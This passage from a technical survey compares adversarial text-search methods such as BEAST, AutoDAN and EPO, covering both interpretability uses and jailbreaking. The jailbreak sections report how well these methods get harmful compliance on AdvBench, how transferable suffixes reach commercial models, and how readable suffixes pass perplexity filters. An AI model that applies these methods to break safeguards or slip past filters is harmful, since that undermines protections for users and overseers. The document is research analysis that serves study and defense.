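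The program also stores the best text it has scored at any length and returns it. For adversarial text, the score is the perplexity of the target output given the prompt, so a low score means the model is likely to produce the target. The perplexity of the searched text itself does not affect this score.

None of these steps needs a derivative, so BEAST skips the backward pass. Cardoso and colleagues point out that the forward pass that scores a candidate can also give the distribution for sampling the next token, because the model predicts a next token at every position it reads.

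BEAST still needs access that few commercial services provide. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a library that puts many of these search methods behind one interface, lists the model's full logits as a requirement. The candidate tokens can come from a different model, though. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) used BEAST on classifiers and drew the tokens from a small separate language model. This partly defeats the purpose of the original design, which samples from the target model to keep the text readable and its perplexity low.

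Sadasivan and colleagues set k1 and k2 to the same number, k. With their usual settings for 7-billion-parameter models (k = 15 and L = 40), the search scores 225 candidates in each of 39 rounds, or 8,775 in total, compared with about 256,000 in the usual GCG run.

A larger k gives the search more candidates to choose from, which makes it slower but more successful. On the chat model Vicuna-7B, Sadasivan and colleagues report a success rate of 66% in 10 seconds with k = 3, and 98% in 2.65 minutes with k = 15. A larger k also makes the text less readable, because a larger sample includes less probable tokens.

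### Two rounds by hand

Take k1 = k2 = 2, the fixed prompt "She bought", and an imaginary neuron that responds to citrus fruit. The objective is the neuron's activation at the last token. Suppose the first draw gives "a" and "some". The next two rounds might go like this, with invented numbers:

| Round | Text so far | Token drawn | Probability | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She bought a | new | 0.10 | 0.1 |
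| 1 | She bought a | lemon | 0.01 | 2.0 |
| 1 | She bought some | fresh | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| 1 | She bought some | milk | 0.03 | 0.4 |
| 2 | She bought a lemon | tree | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| 2 | She bought a lemon | and | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| 2 | She bought some fresh | fruit | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| 2 | She bought some fresh | oranges | 0.02 | 3.1 |

After round 1, the search keeps "She bought a lemon" and "She bought some fresh". After round 2, it keeps "She bought some fresh oranges" and "She bought some fresh fruit". If it had kept only the best text in round 1, it would have continued from "lemon" and never reached "oranges". But both texts in the beam now start with "She bought some fresh". The kept texts can end up as small variations on one another in larger beams too.

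### What the draw leaves out

Suppose "grapefruit" would have given an activation of 5.0 after "some fresh", but the model gives it a probability of only 0.001. BEAST can't choose it unless it comes up in the draw. In n independent draws, a token of probability p comes up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 15 draws, that gives:

| Probability of the token | Chance that it comes up |
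|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79% |
| 0.01 | 14% |
| 0.001 | 1.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.15% |

The true chances are higher because BEAST draws tokens without replacement, so each draw raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens. The difference is small when the probability is spread over many tokens and large when one token has most of it.

BEAST can still reach a rare word because it samples tokens after every text in the beam. If all 15 texts give a token a probability of 0.01, BEAST will draw it after at least one of them about 90% of the time. Rare phrases are much harder to reach. The chance of drawing three particular tokens in a row, each with probability 0.01, is about 1 in 365 from any one starting text, and the unfinished phrase also has to be kept in the selection after each round. GCG, however, can try a token of any probability if it ranks highly enough by the derivative.

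How much the restriction limits the search depends on how certain the model is about the next token. If 100 tokens each have a probability of 0.01, BEAST draws 15 of them and picks the one that best suits the objective without making the text less plausible, because every option was equally likely.

For example, if one token has a probability of 0.9 and 100 others have 0.001 each, at least 14 of the 15 different tokens BEAST draws must be rare. If the likely token has no advantage on the objective, a rare token will win at least 14 times out of 15, compared with one time in ten in ordinary text. The token's average surprisal rises from about 0.8 nats to 6.5, a perplexity of more than 600.

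At uncertain positions, the search can therefore choose among several tokens without making the text less plausible. The start of a new sentence is usually uncertain, while the second half of a split word is usually predictable. At the position where the model is confident, a top-p rule with p = 0.9 would instead allow only the likely token, which protects the text but leaves the search nothing to choose.

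The example also shows why text made of tokens the model itself predicts may not read like the model's own writing. A single draw from the distribution gives a typical token, but the token BEAST picks from 15 draws may not be typical, and BEAST makes 39 such picks in a row without checking whether the sentence makes sense. Because the model's predictions depend on the preceding text, a few fragments of a web page make more fragments likely, so each new token can be fairly probable even when the text as a whole is incoherent.

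### Why the text grows only at the end

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so adding a token at the end doesn't change the probabilities of the earlier tokens. Changing a token in the middle alters the context for every token after it, and a word that fits well after "She bought" may not fit before "fresh oranges". BEAST avoids this problem by only adding tokens at the end.

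The drawback is that the search can't revise an early choice. A token also has to score well right away to stay in the beam. "Fresh" stayed because its activation of 0.6 happened to beat the 0.4 of "milk". With an activation of 0.3 it would have dropped out, and "oranges" with it.

Cardoso and colleagues describe another problem, which arises when the objective reads a feature at the last token. If a feature responds only to the word "foo" and the text already ends in "foo", appending any other token moves the reading to a position where the feature is inactive, so the search produces "foo foo foo". Better words before a single "foo" might raise the activation more, but BEAST cannot insert them there. They therefore allowed insertions in the middle of the text when they used beam search in their own method. Plain BEAST still came fairly close to GCG on internal features.

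Adding tokens only at the end also fixes how long BEAST's search lasts. BEAST finishes when it has written the last token, whereas GCG can keep improving a 20-token suffix for as long as it runs. To use more compute with BEAST, the searcher has to widen the beam, lengthen the text or start again.

### The original tests

In early 2024, Sadasivan and colleagues tested BEAST on seven open models, using the first 100 requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues had published along with GCG. They gave each search one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. The model then answered each prompt five times, and the attack counted as a success if at least one reply contained no standard refusal phrase.

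In the first version of the paper, the best rival on Vicuna-7B was PAIR, which has another language model write and revise the prompts. PAIR reached a 46% success rate in one minute, against 89% for BEAST. The conference version added GCG, which reached 58%. The table gives the one-minute rates from the conference version.

| Model | No attack | BEAST | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7% | 89% | 46% | 58% |
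| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 82% | 44% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 83% | 60% | 72% |
| Guanaco-7B | 93% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Falcon-7B | 97% | 100% | 98% | not run |
| Pythia-7B | 99% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0% | 9% | 2% | 1% |

The results on Guanaco, Falcon and Pythia are of little use for judging the attacks. These models already passed the test on at least 93% of the requests with no attack, so a perfect method could add at most 7 points, and a useless one would still score above 90%. Mistral's results are more informative because its starting rate was 43%.

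Of the remaining models, BEAST easily broke the safety training of the two Vicuna models but mostly failed against LLaMA-2, whose developers had trained it more carefully to refuse. The other methods did even worse on LLaMA-2. In the first version of the paper, Sadasivan and colleagues call BEAST's poor result on LLaMA-2 a limitation of their attack. The conference version adds that BEAST did succeed on almost every request for fake news.

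The time limit favours BEAST, which was built for speed. With two minutes instead of one, most of the gap on Vicuna-7B closed, with GCG reaching 92% and BEAST 96%. On Vicuna-13B the gap stayed wide, with GCG at 58% and BEAST at 93%.

Counting a request as a success if any of five replies contains no refusal phrase raises all the success rates. If each reply had an independent 36% chance of containing no refusal phrase, 89% of the requests would count as successes, so the rates shouldn't be read as the chance that a single reply goes wrong. The rule is still fairly realistic, because an attacker can also ask five times, and this takes little computation compared with the attack. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one step of BEAST on Llama 3.1 8B takes as much computation as about 58 replies of 256 tokens.

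Sadasivan and colleagues also showed human raters 50 prompts with Vicuna-7B's replies. The raters judged that the reply gave the harmful information in 96% of cases, close to the phrase check's 98%, so the phrase check seems to have worked for this one model. The two kinds of judge differed far more in Akar's test of GCG on Gemma-2-2B.

BEAST can also look for one suffix that works on many requests. It adds up the model's logits over the requests, draws tokens from the combined distribution, and sums the scores. Sadasivan and colleagues searched on ten requests at a time, and the suffixes they found worked on 84% of 80 new requests to Vicuna-7B. In a separate test with 25 requests, they searched on the two Vicuna models together. When they tried the results on commercial models, 40% worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 12% on GPT-4-Turbo.

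### How readable the text is

Sadasivan and colleagues describe BEAST's text as readable, but they did not have people rate it. Their evidence is a test with a perplexity filter, which blocks any prompt whose perplexity is higher than that of every plain AdvBench request. The filter lowered the one-minute success rate on Vicuna-7B from 89% to 70%, and the rate was still 70% after two minutes and after a full run.

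With one minute per prompt, PAIR lost less, as the filter cut its success rate from 46% to 40%. AutoDAN (Liu et al.), a genetic algorithm that starts from human-written prompts, had no time limit and succeeded every time, with or without the filter. A different method also called AutoDAN (Zhu et al.), a gradient search that also scores fluency, took 66 minutes per prompt and fell from 70% to 48%. The comparison has no filtered result for GCG, whose text should be the easiest for such a filter to stop.

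Most of BEAST's successful attacks passed the filter, but the filter was lenient because a single odd request among the plain ones is enough to set its threshold. With the filter, the best beam size was k = 7, not 15, which fits the trade-off between success and readability. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) later applied the same, much stricter limit to BEAST and four other attacks.

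The printed examples look worse than "readable" suggests. A suffix for a question about eating watermelon seeds starts like a sentence, breaks off at a hyphen, and ends in what may be a misspelled "eucalyptus". It is still closer to language than most of GCG's results.

To make the text more natural, Sadasivan and colleagues tried using the objective to choose only every nth token and sampling the rest from the model as usual. They kept the number of chosen tokens the same, so the text became n times as long.

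| Objective chooses | Success rate | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| every token | 92% | 2.58 |
| every 2nd token | 100% | 3.13 |
| every 3rd token | 84% | 3.88 |
| every 4th token | 96% | 4.68 |
| every 5th token | 100% | 5.57 |

They conclude that spacing out the chosen tokens does not reduce success. The rates vary without a trend, and all of them are multiples of 4, which would fit a test with only 25 requests, so the test could easily miss a moderate loss. They also assume that readability improves but don't measure it. Still, the idea is easy to apply and addresses the right problem, because it limits how often the selection can push the text away from what the model would have written.

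### Making a model give wrong answers

BEAST can also search without a target output. Sadasivan and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and looked for suffixes that made the model's reply as improbable as possible by the model's own probabilities. They expected this to make the model answer badly.

BEAST's suffixes moderately reduced the share of correct answers from both models. Human raters judged 63% of Vicuna-7B's answers correct without a suffix and 48% with one. For LLaMA-2-7B, the figures were 59% and 47%. GPT-4, used as a second judge, rated fewer answers correct in every case but also found a drop, from 54% to 33% for Vicuna and from 45% to 32% for LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2 had resisted almost all the harmful requests, yet it was nearly as easy to lead into error as Vicuna, so training a model to refuse such requests evidently gives it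 little protection against this kind of attack.

The raters also found that 22% of Vicuna's answers no longer addressed the original question, compared with 2% of LLaMA-2's. GPT-4's evaluation gave 55% and 40%, so the two evaluations applied different standards of relevance. The raters found Vicuna's answer to the plain question more readable than its answer to the question with a suffix in 78% of cases. This is the paper's only human rating of readability, and it covers the model's replies, not the text that BEAST wrote.

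Some of the errors barely count as errors. When asked whether rats are good at cooking, LLaMA-2 answered as a fictional chef, but the suffix had mentioned fiction and an award-winning rat, so the model was answering a different question from the one the raters saw. Sadasivan and colleagues compared the suffixes only with no suffix. Comparing them with suffixes of the same length that the model wrote without any search would have shown how much of the drop comes from the search and how much from having 40 stray tokens after the question.

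### BEAST with a larger budget

A minute on one processor is a tight limit. The two later comparisons below gave every method more compute, and BEAST ranked near the bottom in both.

*Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents write new search algorithms, ran 33 existing methods on a harmless task. Each method searched for a 15-token text that would make a model output ten tokens picked at random from its vocabulary. BEAST's average loss over five models was 13.58, against 4.43 for GCG, even though BEAST ran several beam searches and kept the best result. BEAST is very unlikely to find the obvious solution, which is to ask the model to repeat the ten tokens, because that request contains a string of tokens that no model would predict.

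On this task, the gap seems to come at least as much from having no gradient as from the restriction to likely tokens. A random search that also had no gradient but could use any token scored 12.33, which is hardly better.

Ben-Tov and Sharif used a more typical target, the opening words of a compliant answer. They ran 14 methods on four newer models with 8 to 26 billion parameters and ranked them by the lowest loss each reached with a 20-token suffix. BEAST again trailed most of the others, although it stopped after using less than a tenth of the compute it was allowed.

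The same ranking helps show how much GCG's gradient contributes. RAL, a relative of GCG, replaces the gradient with random numbers but keeps the exact check. Its average rank was about 5 and GCG's was about 4.5, a difference well within the margin of error. PAL, the version of RAL that uses the gradient, ranked about 3, a significant improvement, though it also tried more candidates per step. So the gradient probably helps, but a search can do well on this task without one. BEAST's low rank must therefore have causes other than the lack of a gradient. Unlike RAL, BEAST draws only from the model's predictions, can't revise its text, and stops early, and the ranking doesn't separate the effects of these three differences.

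## AutoDAN and Evolutionary Prompt Optimization: gradient search with a fluency score

BEAST would almost never draw "grapefruit" after "She bought some fresh". A fluency penalty lets the search try any word, but takes points off for improbable ones. When the search is choosing a single next token, the score is

score = f(t) + λ × ln p(token)

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the second term can only lower the score. The table applies this to the imaginary citrus neuron, with three values of λ.

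| Token | Probability | Activation | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 0.7 | Score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit | 0.10 | 1.8 | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| oranges | 0.02 | 3.1 | −0.81 | 0.36 | 1.14 |
| grapefruit | 0.001 | 5.0 | −1.91 | 0.16 | 1.55 |

The search picks "fruit" at λ = 1, "oranges" at 0.7 and "grapefruit" at 0.5, so halving λ moves the choice from the most probable word to the least probable. λ sets how much activation counts the same as one nat of log-probability, so the right value depends on the scale of the activations. If this neuron's activations were ten times as large, the search would pick "grapefruit" even at λ = 1.

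### Scoring fluency twice: AutoDAN (Zhu et al.)

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried adding the fluency penalty to GCG's exact check of the candidates, but found that the gradient ranking had often already excluded every readable token. Their own method, AutoDAN (Zhu et al.), scores fluency both when it lists the candidates and when it checks them.

The text grows to the right, as in BEAST, and the search settles each token before moving on:

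1. Put a random token in the new position. Compute the derivative of the target's log-probability for every token that could go there, and the model's own log-probability for each of them given the text so far.
2. Rank the whole vocabulary by w₁ × (estimated gain from the derivative) + log-probability, and keep the top 512.
3. Run the model on each of the 512 and compute w₂ × (log-probability of the target) + (log-probability of the token).
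4. Draw one token, favouring high scores, and repeat from step 1 with that token in place. Stop when the same token comes top for a second time, which takes about four rounds.

The two weights multiply the target instead of the fluency, so they work like 1/λ. Zhu and colleagues used w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 100, which differ because a derivative and a log-probability are on different scales. With w₂ = 100, a token ten times less probable than another scores the same in step 3 if it makes the target 2.3% more probable. This penalty is weak, and much of the readability seems to come from step 2. When Zhu and colleagues removed fluency from step 2 but kept it in step 3, the text's perplexity rose above 100.

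Adding log-probabilities also helps with the problem BEAST has at predictable positions. After "by", many tokens would fit and their log-probabilities are similar, so the target determines which one is chosen. After "by inject", almost nothing fits except "ing", and every other token has such a low log-probability that the target rarely changes the choice.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on requests from AdvBench. They searched for a suffix on either 25 requests or a single one, then tried it on 25 new requests. They also set up a perplexity filter with a threshold of 884, which blocks 10% of ordinary user prompts. These are the success rates for Vicuna-7B by the refusal-phrase check:

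| Method | Suffix from 25 requests | Same, with filter | Suffix from 1 request | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 96.4% | 0% | 44.0% | 287,884 |
| GCG with penalty in the check | 86.9% | 21.1% | 34.4% | 1,143 |
| AutoDAN (Zhu et al.) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 77.6% | 12 |

Requiring readability lowered the success rate by about eight points when the search used 25 requests. When it used only one, all three methods succeeded on that request, but the readable suffix worked much better on new requests than GCG's did. The phrase check somewhat overcounts successes. In a separate set of replies from Vicuna-7B, it counted 97% as successes, while human labellers counted 86%.

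Low perplexity may not explain the better results on new requests. The penalised version of GCG also had far lower perplexity than plain GCG, but it did worse on Vicuna (34% against 44%) and better on Guanaco (70% against 58%). The suffixes also differ in length, since GCG's have 20 tokens and AutoDAN (Zhu et al.) usually needed up to 50 to reach its best success rate.

The suffixes also transferred better to other models. Zhu and colleagues found suffixes using only Vicuna-7B, and these worked on 66% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 29% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 17% and 0% for GCG. Many of the readable suffixes are instructions about style or setting, which other models can also follow.

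A perplexity of 12 is about a tenth of the median for real user prompts, which was 126, so a filter strict enough to push the success rate below 60% would also block more than 90% of ordinary prompts. But text that much more predictable than what people type isn't quite natural. Zhu and colleagues measured perplexity with Vicuna-13B, a larger relative of the model they attacked, and the two may assign high probability to some of the same odd text.

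The weights that worked on Vicuna failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refuses more firmly. Here the search used one request, and GPT-4 judged the replies.

| Setting | Success on new requests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| w₂ = 70 | 10.4% | 197 |
| w₂ = 100 | 11.3% | 225 |
| w₂ = 150 | 35.0% | 769 |
| GCG | 11.7% | 338,283 |

Raising w₂ by 50% roughly tripled both the success rate and the perplexity. The comparison with GCG is shaky because GCG's success rate on the request it searched on has a mean of 33.3% and a standard deviation of 57.7, exactly what one success in three runs would give.

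### One text for every λ: EPO

AutoDAN (Zhu et al.) users must choose the weights before the search starts, and may learn only afterwards that they chose badly. Thompson and colleagues had the same problem with activating text. They found no reliable rule for choosing the weight λ, because the best value depends on the feature and on how fluent the researcher needs the text to be. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), searches with several values of λ at once, so the researcher can choose between them after the search.

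The objective subtracts the text's cross-entropy H(t):

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ × H(t)

EPO keeps a population of texts in numbered slots, and each slot has its own λ. Thompson and colleagues used 12-token texts and eight slots, with λ running from 0.1 to 10 and each value almost twice the one before. A step goes as follows:

1. For each of the eight texts, run a backward pass on the objective, including the fluency term. This gives an estimate for every token at every position.
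2. At each position, keep the 512 tokens with the best estimates.
3. Make 32 copies of each text. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from the 512. That gives 256 candidates.
4. Run the model on all 256 and compute f(t) and H(t) for each.
5. For each slot, keep the candidate with the highest L_λ for that slot's λ.

The search starts from random texts and runs for 300 steps. With a single slot and λ = 0, EPO has no population and no penalty, so it becomes GCG.

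All the slots are filled from the same 256 candidates, so progress in one slot can spread to others. For example, a copy of a very fluent text might gain a lot of activation from one swap and take a slot with a low λ. The same text can also fill several slots. Thompson and colleagues tried requiring a different text in every slot, and the results were substantially worse.

Both GCG and EPO often get stuck, so EPO restarts every 30 steps. It picks a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the text that scores best with that λ, and discards the other seven. This makes the population much worse at first, because the same text is now used for every λ, but within about ten steps the texts are usually better than before at every level of fluency.

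EPO computes one gradient for the combined objective, while AutoDAN (Zhu et al.) adds the log-probabilities separately when it ranks the candidates. Thompson and colleagues think the separate ranking is probably more reliable, but it needs a second weight. EPO partly makes up for not ranking this way by keeping a long list of candidates. In Thompson and colleagues' rough experience, keeping 32 tokens per position instead of 512 made the search converge faster but the text much less fluent. This fits Zhu and colleagues' findings, because a short list ranked mostly by effect is likely to leave out the readable tokens.

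The model that scores fluency can differ from the target model, as long as both use the same tokenizer. Larger models gave texts that people found easier to understand. Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B both as the target and to score fluency.

*Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) used EPO to find prompts that move a model's internal state away from a chosen persona. Graham and colleagues built two extensions of EPO that use other language models to rewrite the texts. Cardoso and colleagues found that EPO usually reached lower activations than GCG on SAE latents.

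### The frontier for "dog"

Thompson and colleagues used two runs of EPO to find the "canine" text, which Pythia-12B continues with "dog". Seven texts made up the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other text they found was both more fluent and more effective than one of these. The logit difference is the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token. The last column, calculated from the earlier columns, gives the values of λ for which each text would score better than the other six.

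| Text | Logit difference | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | Wins when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 72 | 4.28 | above 10.9 |
| the same, ending in "startle your" | 0.97 | 91 | 4.51 | 5.1 to 10.9 |
| the same, ending in "rile your" | 1.13 | 94 | 4.54 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 208 | 5.34 | 0.71 to 2.7 |
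| the same, with "and" for "is" | 3.59 | 341 | 5.83 | 0.33 to 0.71 |
| a version with code symbols | 4.57 | 6,718 | 8.81 | 0.05 to 0.33 |
| mostly fragments, starting with "canine" | 4.62 | 18,840 | 9.84 | below 0.05 |

The first two texts show how the last column is calculated. Replacing "a" with "your" raises the logit difference by 2.55 and the cross-entropy by 0.234 nats, so the swap is worth making if λ is less than 2.55 / 0.234, or 10.9. EPO's λ only ran from 0.1 to 10, so the first and last texts would have scored below their neighbours in every slot. They probably filled one earlier in a run, before the search found the others.

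As the texts become less fluent, the gain in logit difference per extra nat of cross-entropy falls very quickly, from about 11 units at the fluent end to 0.05 between the last two texts. After the first text, the model rates "dog" about a fifth as probable as the most probable continuation. After the text with a perplexity of 208, "dog" is 26 times as probable as the runner-up, and after the text with a perplexity of 18,840, it is about 100 times as probable. There is little reason to go beyond a perplexity of 208 if the only goal is to make the model output "dog".

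Ordinary text averages 3.7 nats in 12-token slices, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The first text is half a standard deviation above that mean. The one at 208 is one and a half above, so many real fragments are harder to predict. The last two are 4.6 and 5.6 standard deviations above, far beyond what one would expect to find in a document.

The other two target words followed a similar curve. For "grand", the logit difference was 4.23 at a perplexity of 211 and only 4.87 at 1,481. For "AI", it rose from −6.66 at a perplexity of 46 to 3.09 at 175, and then to 4.54 at 10,989.

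Results varied more across neurons. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons. For three of them, the table compares the highest activation from a text with a perplexity below 100 with the highest from any text.

| Neuron's layer | Best below perplexity 100 | Best overall | Perplexity of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 156,520 |
| 12 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 14,559 |
| 17 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 7,854 |

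The limit reduces activation by 16% in layer 17 and by 61% in layer 2. Any single λ would have suited some of these neurons badly, which is the main argument for searching along the whole frontier. However, each neuron had only one run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

### Sixty runs on the "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues tested how much EPO's results depend on chance by running it 60 times on the neuron in layer 10 that responds to "for example", starting each run from different random texts. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 when only texts with a cross-entropy below 5 nats were counted.

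This spread is larger than most of the differences between methods or settings that one would want to measure. It could also mislead a researcher about the neuron. Unrelated texts also activate it, with values up to about 5, so a run that stops at 2.4 would return one of those, and the researcher couldn't tell from the text that the search had failed.

The best runs found text that was both fluent and effective. The most fluent of these texts, "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", reached an activation of 7.34, about 72% of the highest. Its cross-entropy was 3.48 nats, which makes it slightly more predictable than the average slice of real text. The highest activation, 10.16, came from a string with a cross-entropy of 8.16 nats that starts with "following column:", continues with fragments and symbols, and ends in "example,".

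The odd combinations of phrases that activate this neuron can also be fluent. A text ending in "(ie example, if" scored 6.71 with a cross-entropy of only 3.81 nats. That ending is unnatural, but it hardly raises the average over 12 tokens.

For comparison, Thompson and colleagues scanned 500 million tokens of the Pile for the passages that activate the neuron most. At a cross-entropy of 4 nats, EPO's texts scored 1 to 1.5 units higher than those passages.

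That advantage didn't hold up in a broader test, which searched for texts that moved the model's internal state as far as possible along each of 50 random directions at each of seven layers. EPO clearly beat a scan of 100 million tokens when there was no limit on how strange its texts could be. When its texts had to stay below 6 nats, the two methods were broadly similar, with the scan slightly ahead. For these directions, EPO's advantage came mainly from text that no corpus would contain. Random directions may not represent anything the model uses, so the result may not apply to neurons or SAE latents.

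### When the penalty slows the search

A penalty can't raise the best possible value of f(t), because a search without one can choose the same text. But real searches don't find the best possible text, and a penalty could help them by steering them away from gibberish where they would get stuck. Cardoso and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to GCG, with λ set to 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, and running it on 50 SAE latents from the last layers of Gemma 2 2B, chosen to include many that are hard for GCG to activate. Higher values of λ gave lower activations across the whole set, so the penalty didn't help.

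Cardoso and colleagues also report that human raters found the texts with λ = 1 no easier to interpret, but the scale problem complicates this result. They report that latents in later layers tend to have much higher activations. If each nat lowers the score by only 1 unit on a latent whose activations are large, the penalty may hardly have changed the text. A fairer test would set λ in proportion to each latent's highest known activation.

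Their own method, ADAPT, avoids the cost at the start by introducing the penalty gradually:

λₜ = λ_max / (1 + e^(−s × (t − t_mid)))

Here t is the step, t_mid is the step at which the penalty grows fastest and s sets how sudden the change is. At t_mid, λ is half its maximum. This schedule lets the search first look for any text that activates the latent and then make that text more predictable. ADAPT can also apply the penalty only above a chosen cross-entropy. With a threshold of 6 nats, a text at 5 would not be penalized and a text at 8 would be penalized for 2 nats. Using a threshold seems closer to what most people want, since there's little point in making a text more predictable once it's within the normal range.

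### Edits beyond the single swap

EPO changes one token at a time, so it has trouble inserting words that the tokenizer splits in two. Suppose "grapefruit" is split into "grape" and "fruit", and the text is "She bought some fresh milk today". To replace "milk" with "grapefruit", EPO would have to overwrite both "milk" and "today" in separate steps. After the first step, the text might read "She bought some fresh grape today", which makes little sense.

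Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, added edits that change the length of the text. At each step, their method picks one of four at random:

- delete a token at a random position
- insert a token at a random position
- replace a token at a random position
- add a token at the end

The method samples several different new tokens from a language model's predictions for that position, as BEAST does, and then picks one of them uniformly at random. In the example, it could replace "milk" with "grape" and then insert "fruit", to which the model would assign a very high probability after "grape". The rest of the sentence would stay the same.

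This works only if the text with "grape" alone passes the check. The predictions also use only the words before the gap. A token that fits well after "fresh" might clash with "today", and the search detects this only when it scores the complete text. When Cardoso and colleagues ran EPO on SAE latents, they used both sources of candidates. Half the edits were gradient-ranked swaps, 20% were swaps from the model's predictions, and insertions and deletions made up 15% each.

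Thompson and Sklar also found that a strong search exploits the fluency score. It lowered the perplexity by repeating one token dozens of times, or by finding nonsense to which the scoring model assigned high probability. One such text was unreadable but had a perplexity of 17.6 under Llama-2-7B, well below that of most human writing of similar length.

Thompson and Sklar made two changes to the score. They averaged the cross-entropy over two or three models, because a nonsensical text that gets a high probability from one model will usually get a low probability from another. They also added a penalty for repetition. For each repeated token, the penalty is the number of extra uses raised to the power 1.5, so a token that appears three times adds 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and one that appears five times adds 4^1.5, or 8. The tenth repetition therefore adds more to the penalty than the second,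 but the penalty also applies to ordinary words like "the", as Thompson and Sklar acknowledge.

Perplexity is itself a flawed measure of fluency, even when no search is trying to exploit it. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored a handful of generated texts with OLMo2-13B. A text made of repetitions and one with very simple sentences had the lowest perplexities, while a short, well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest. A large enough λ will therefore lead to dull or repetitive text, even if the search works perfectly.

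### A small penalty that raised accuracy

In an earlier study, a fluency penalty seemed to cost nothing at all. Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, looked for short texts that help GPT-2 large, a model with 774 million parameters, to classify film reviews, Amazon reviews and news articles. The text goes in front of the input, and the model's prediction for the next word gives the answer. Their method, FluentPrompt, moves the embeddings along the gradient, adds random noise that shrinks over time, and rounds to the nearest real tokens at every step. Its objective is

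(1 − λ) × log p(correct label) + λ × log p(text)

They tried five values of λ from 0.003 to 0.3 and report the best one, 0.003. The table compares ten-token texts found with this value and with no penalty.

| Task | Log-perplexity, λ = 0 | Log-perplexity, λ = 0.003 | Accuracy, λ = 0 | Accuracy, λ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 13.8 | 9.9 | 87.6% | 88.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 14.3 | 10.4 | 75.3% | 86.4% |
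| News topics | 15.0 | 10.1 | 74.6% | 76.4% |

The penalty improved both measures on all three tasks, and the differences were statistically significant. On Pythia-12B, Thompson and colleagues always had to worsen one measure to improve the other.

Part of the explanation is that the penalty only moved these texts from extremely improbable to very improbable. A log-perplexity of 10 nats, or a perplexity of about 22,000, is far from fluent and close to the 10.8 nats of guessing uniformly among all tokens. The frontier for "dog" is almost flat at that end, so making the text more plausible there reduced the effect very little.

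FluentPrompt also found some readable texts. With five tokens, the fragment 'Kubrick, "The Shining' gave 87.5% accuracy on film reviews at a perplexity of 13, against 87.6% for a gibberish text with a perplexity above a million. Among the four readable texts that Shi and colleagues print for this task, accuracy falls with perplexity, to 84.4% at a perplexity of 4. That looks like the usual tradeoff, although their four examples for Amazon reviews don't show it.

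The search without a penalty was also weak. On Amazon reviews it averaged 75.3%, slightly less than the 75.8% that GPT-2 reached with no added text. Most of the 11-point gain on that task therefore comes from making an ineffective search work. Cardoso and colleagues saw no such effect when they added a penalty to GCG, but GCG doesn't round embeddings to the nearest token, so it may have needed a penalty less.

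The two studies also measure different things. Thompson and colleagues report the activation or logit difference that EPO was maximising. Shi and colleagues report accuracy, but their search maximised the probability of the correct labels on its training examples. A text can fit those examples through some quirk of the model and fail on others, and a fluency penalty may rule out some of these texts. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern on Vicuna with suffixes searched for on a single request, where GCG's suffixes matched those of AutoDAN (Zhu et al.) on that request but did worse on new ones.

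Finally, natural language may suit classification better. Shi and colleagues found that effective texts tend to be about the subject of the task. They had GPT-3 continue the ten best texts for film reviews and counted an average of 23.4 words related to film or sentiment, compared with 1.3 for random sentences. Effective texts also correct the model's bias towards certain answers. If GPT-2 favours "positive" regardless of the review, a text containing "disappointing" counteracts that bias. Accuracy tended to be higher with texts that, before a review was added, left the model more evenly split between the possible answers, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.75 on the three tasks.

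Shi and colleagues then searched for texts with only these two properties, without using any correct labels. The resulting texts reached 88.2% on film reviews, 85.3% on Amazon reviews and 68.0% on news, compared with 66.5%, 75.8% and 49.7% with no added text. The objective for topic was a kind of fluency score, because it rewarded texts that made both themselves and the review after them more predictable. On this task, more plausible texts are often more useful. The "example" neuron, by contrast, responds most strongly to phrases like "ie for example", which people rarely write.

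## A test on 486 internal features: ADAPT against three earlier methods

The comparisons of GCG and BEAST so far all targeted the model's output. In February 2026, Cardoso and colleagues published a direct comparison on activating text. They ran GCG, BEAST, EPO and their own method, ADAPT, on the same 486 SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. ADAPT combines gradient search with token-restricted search.

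Scanning a corpus takes little compute per latent when one scan serves thousands of latents, but a lot for someone who has just found a single new direction. A scan also can't separate things that always occur together in the corpus. If every passage about tango is in Spanish, the passages that activate a latent most don't show whether it responds to the dance or to the language. A search can try English text about tango, or Spanish text about something else.

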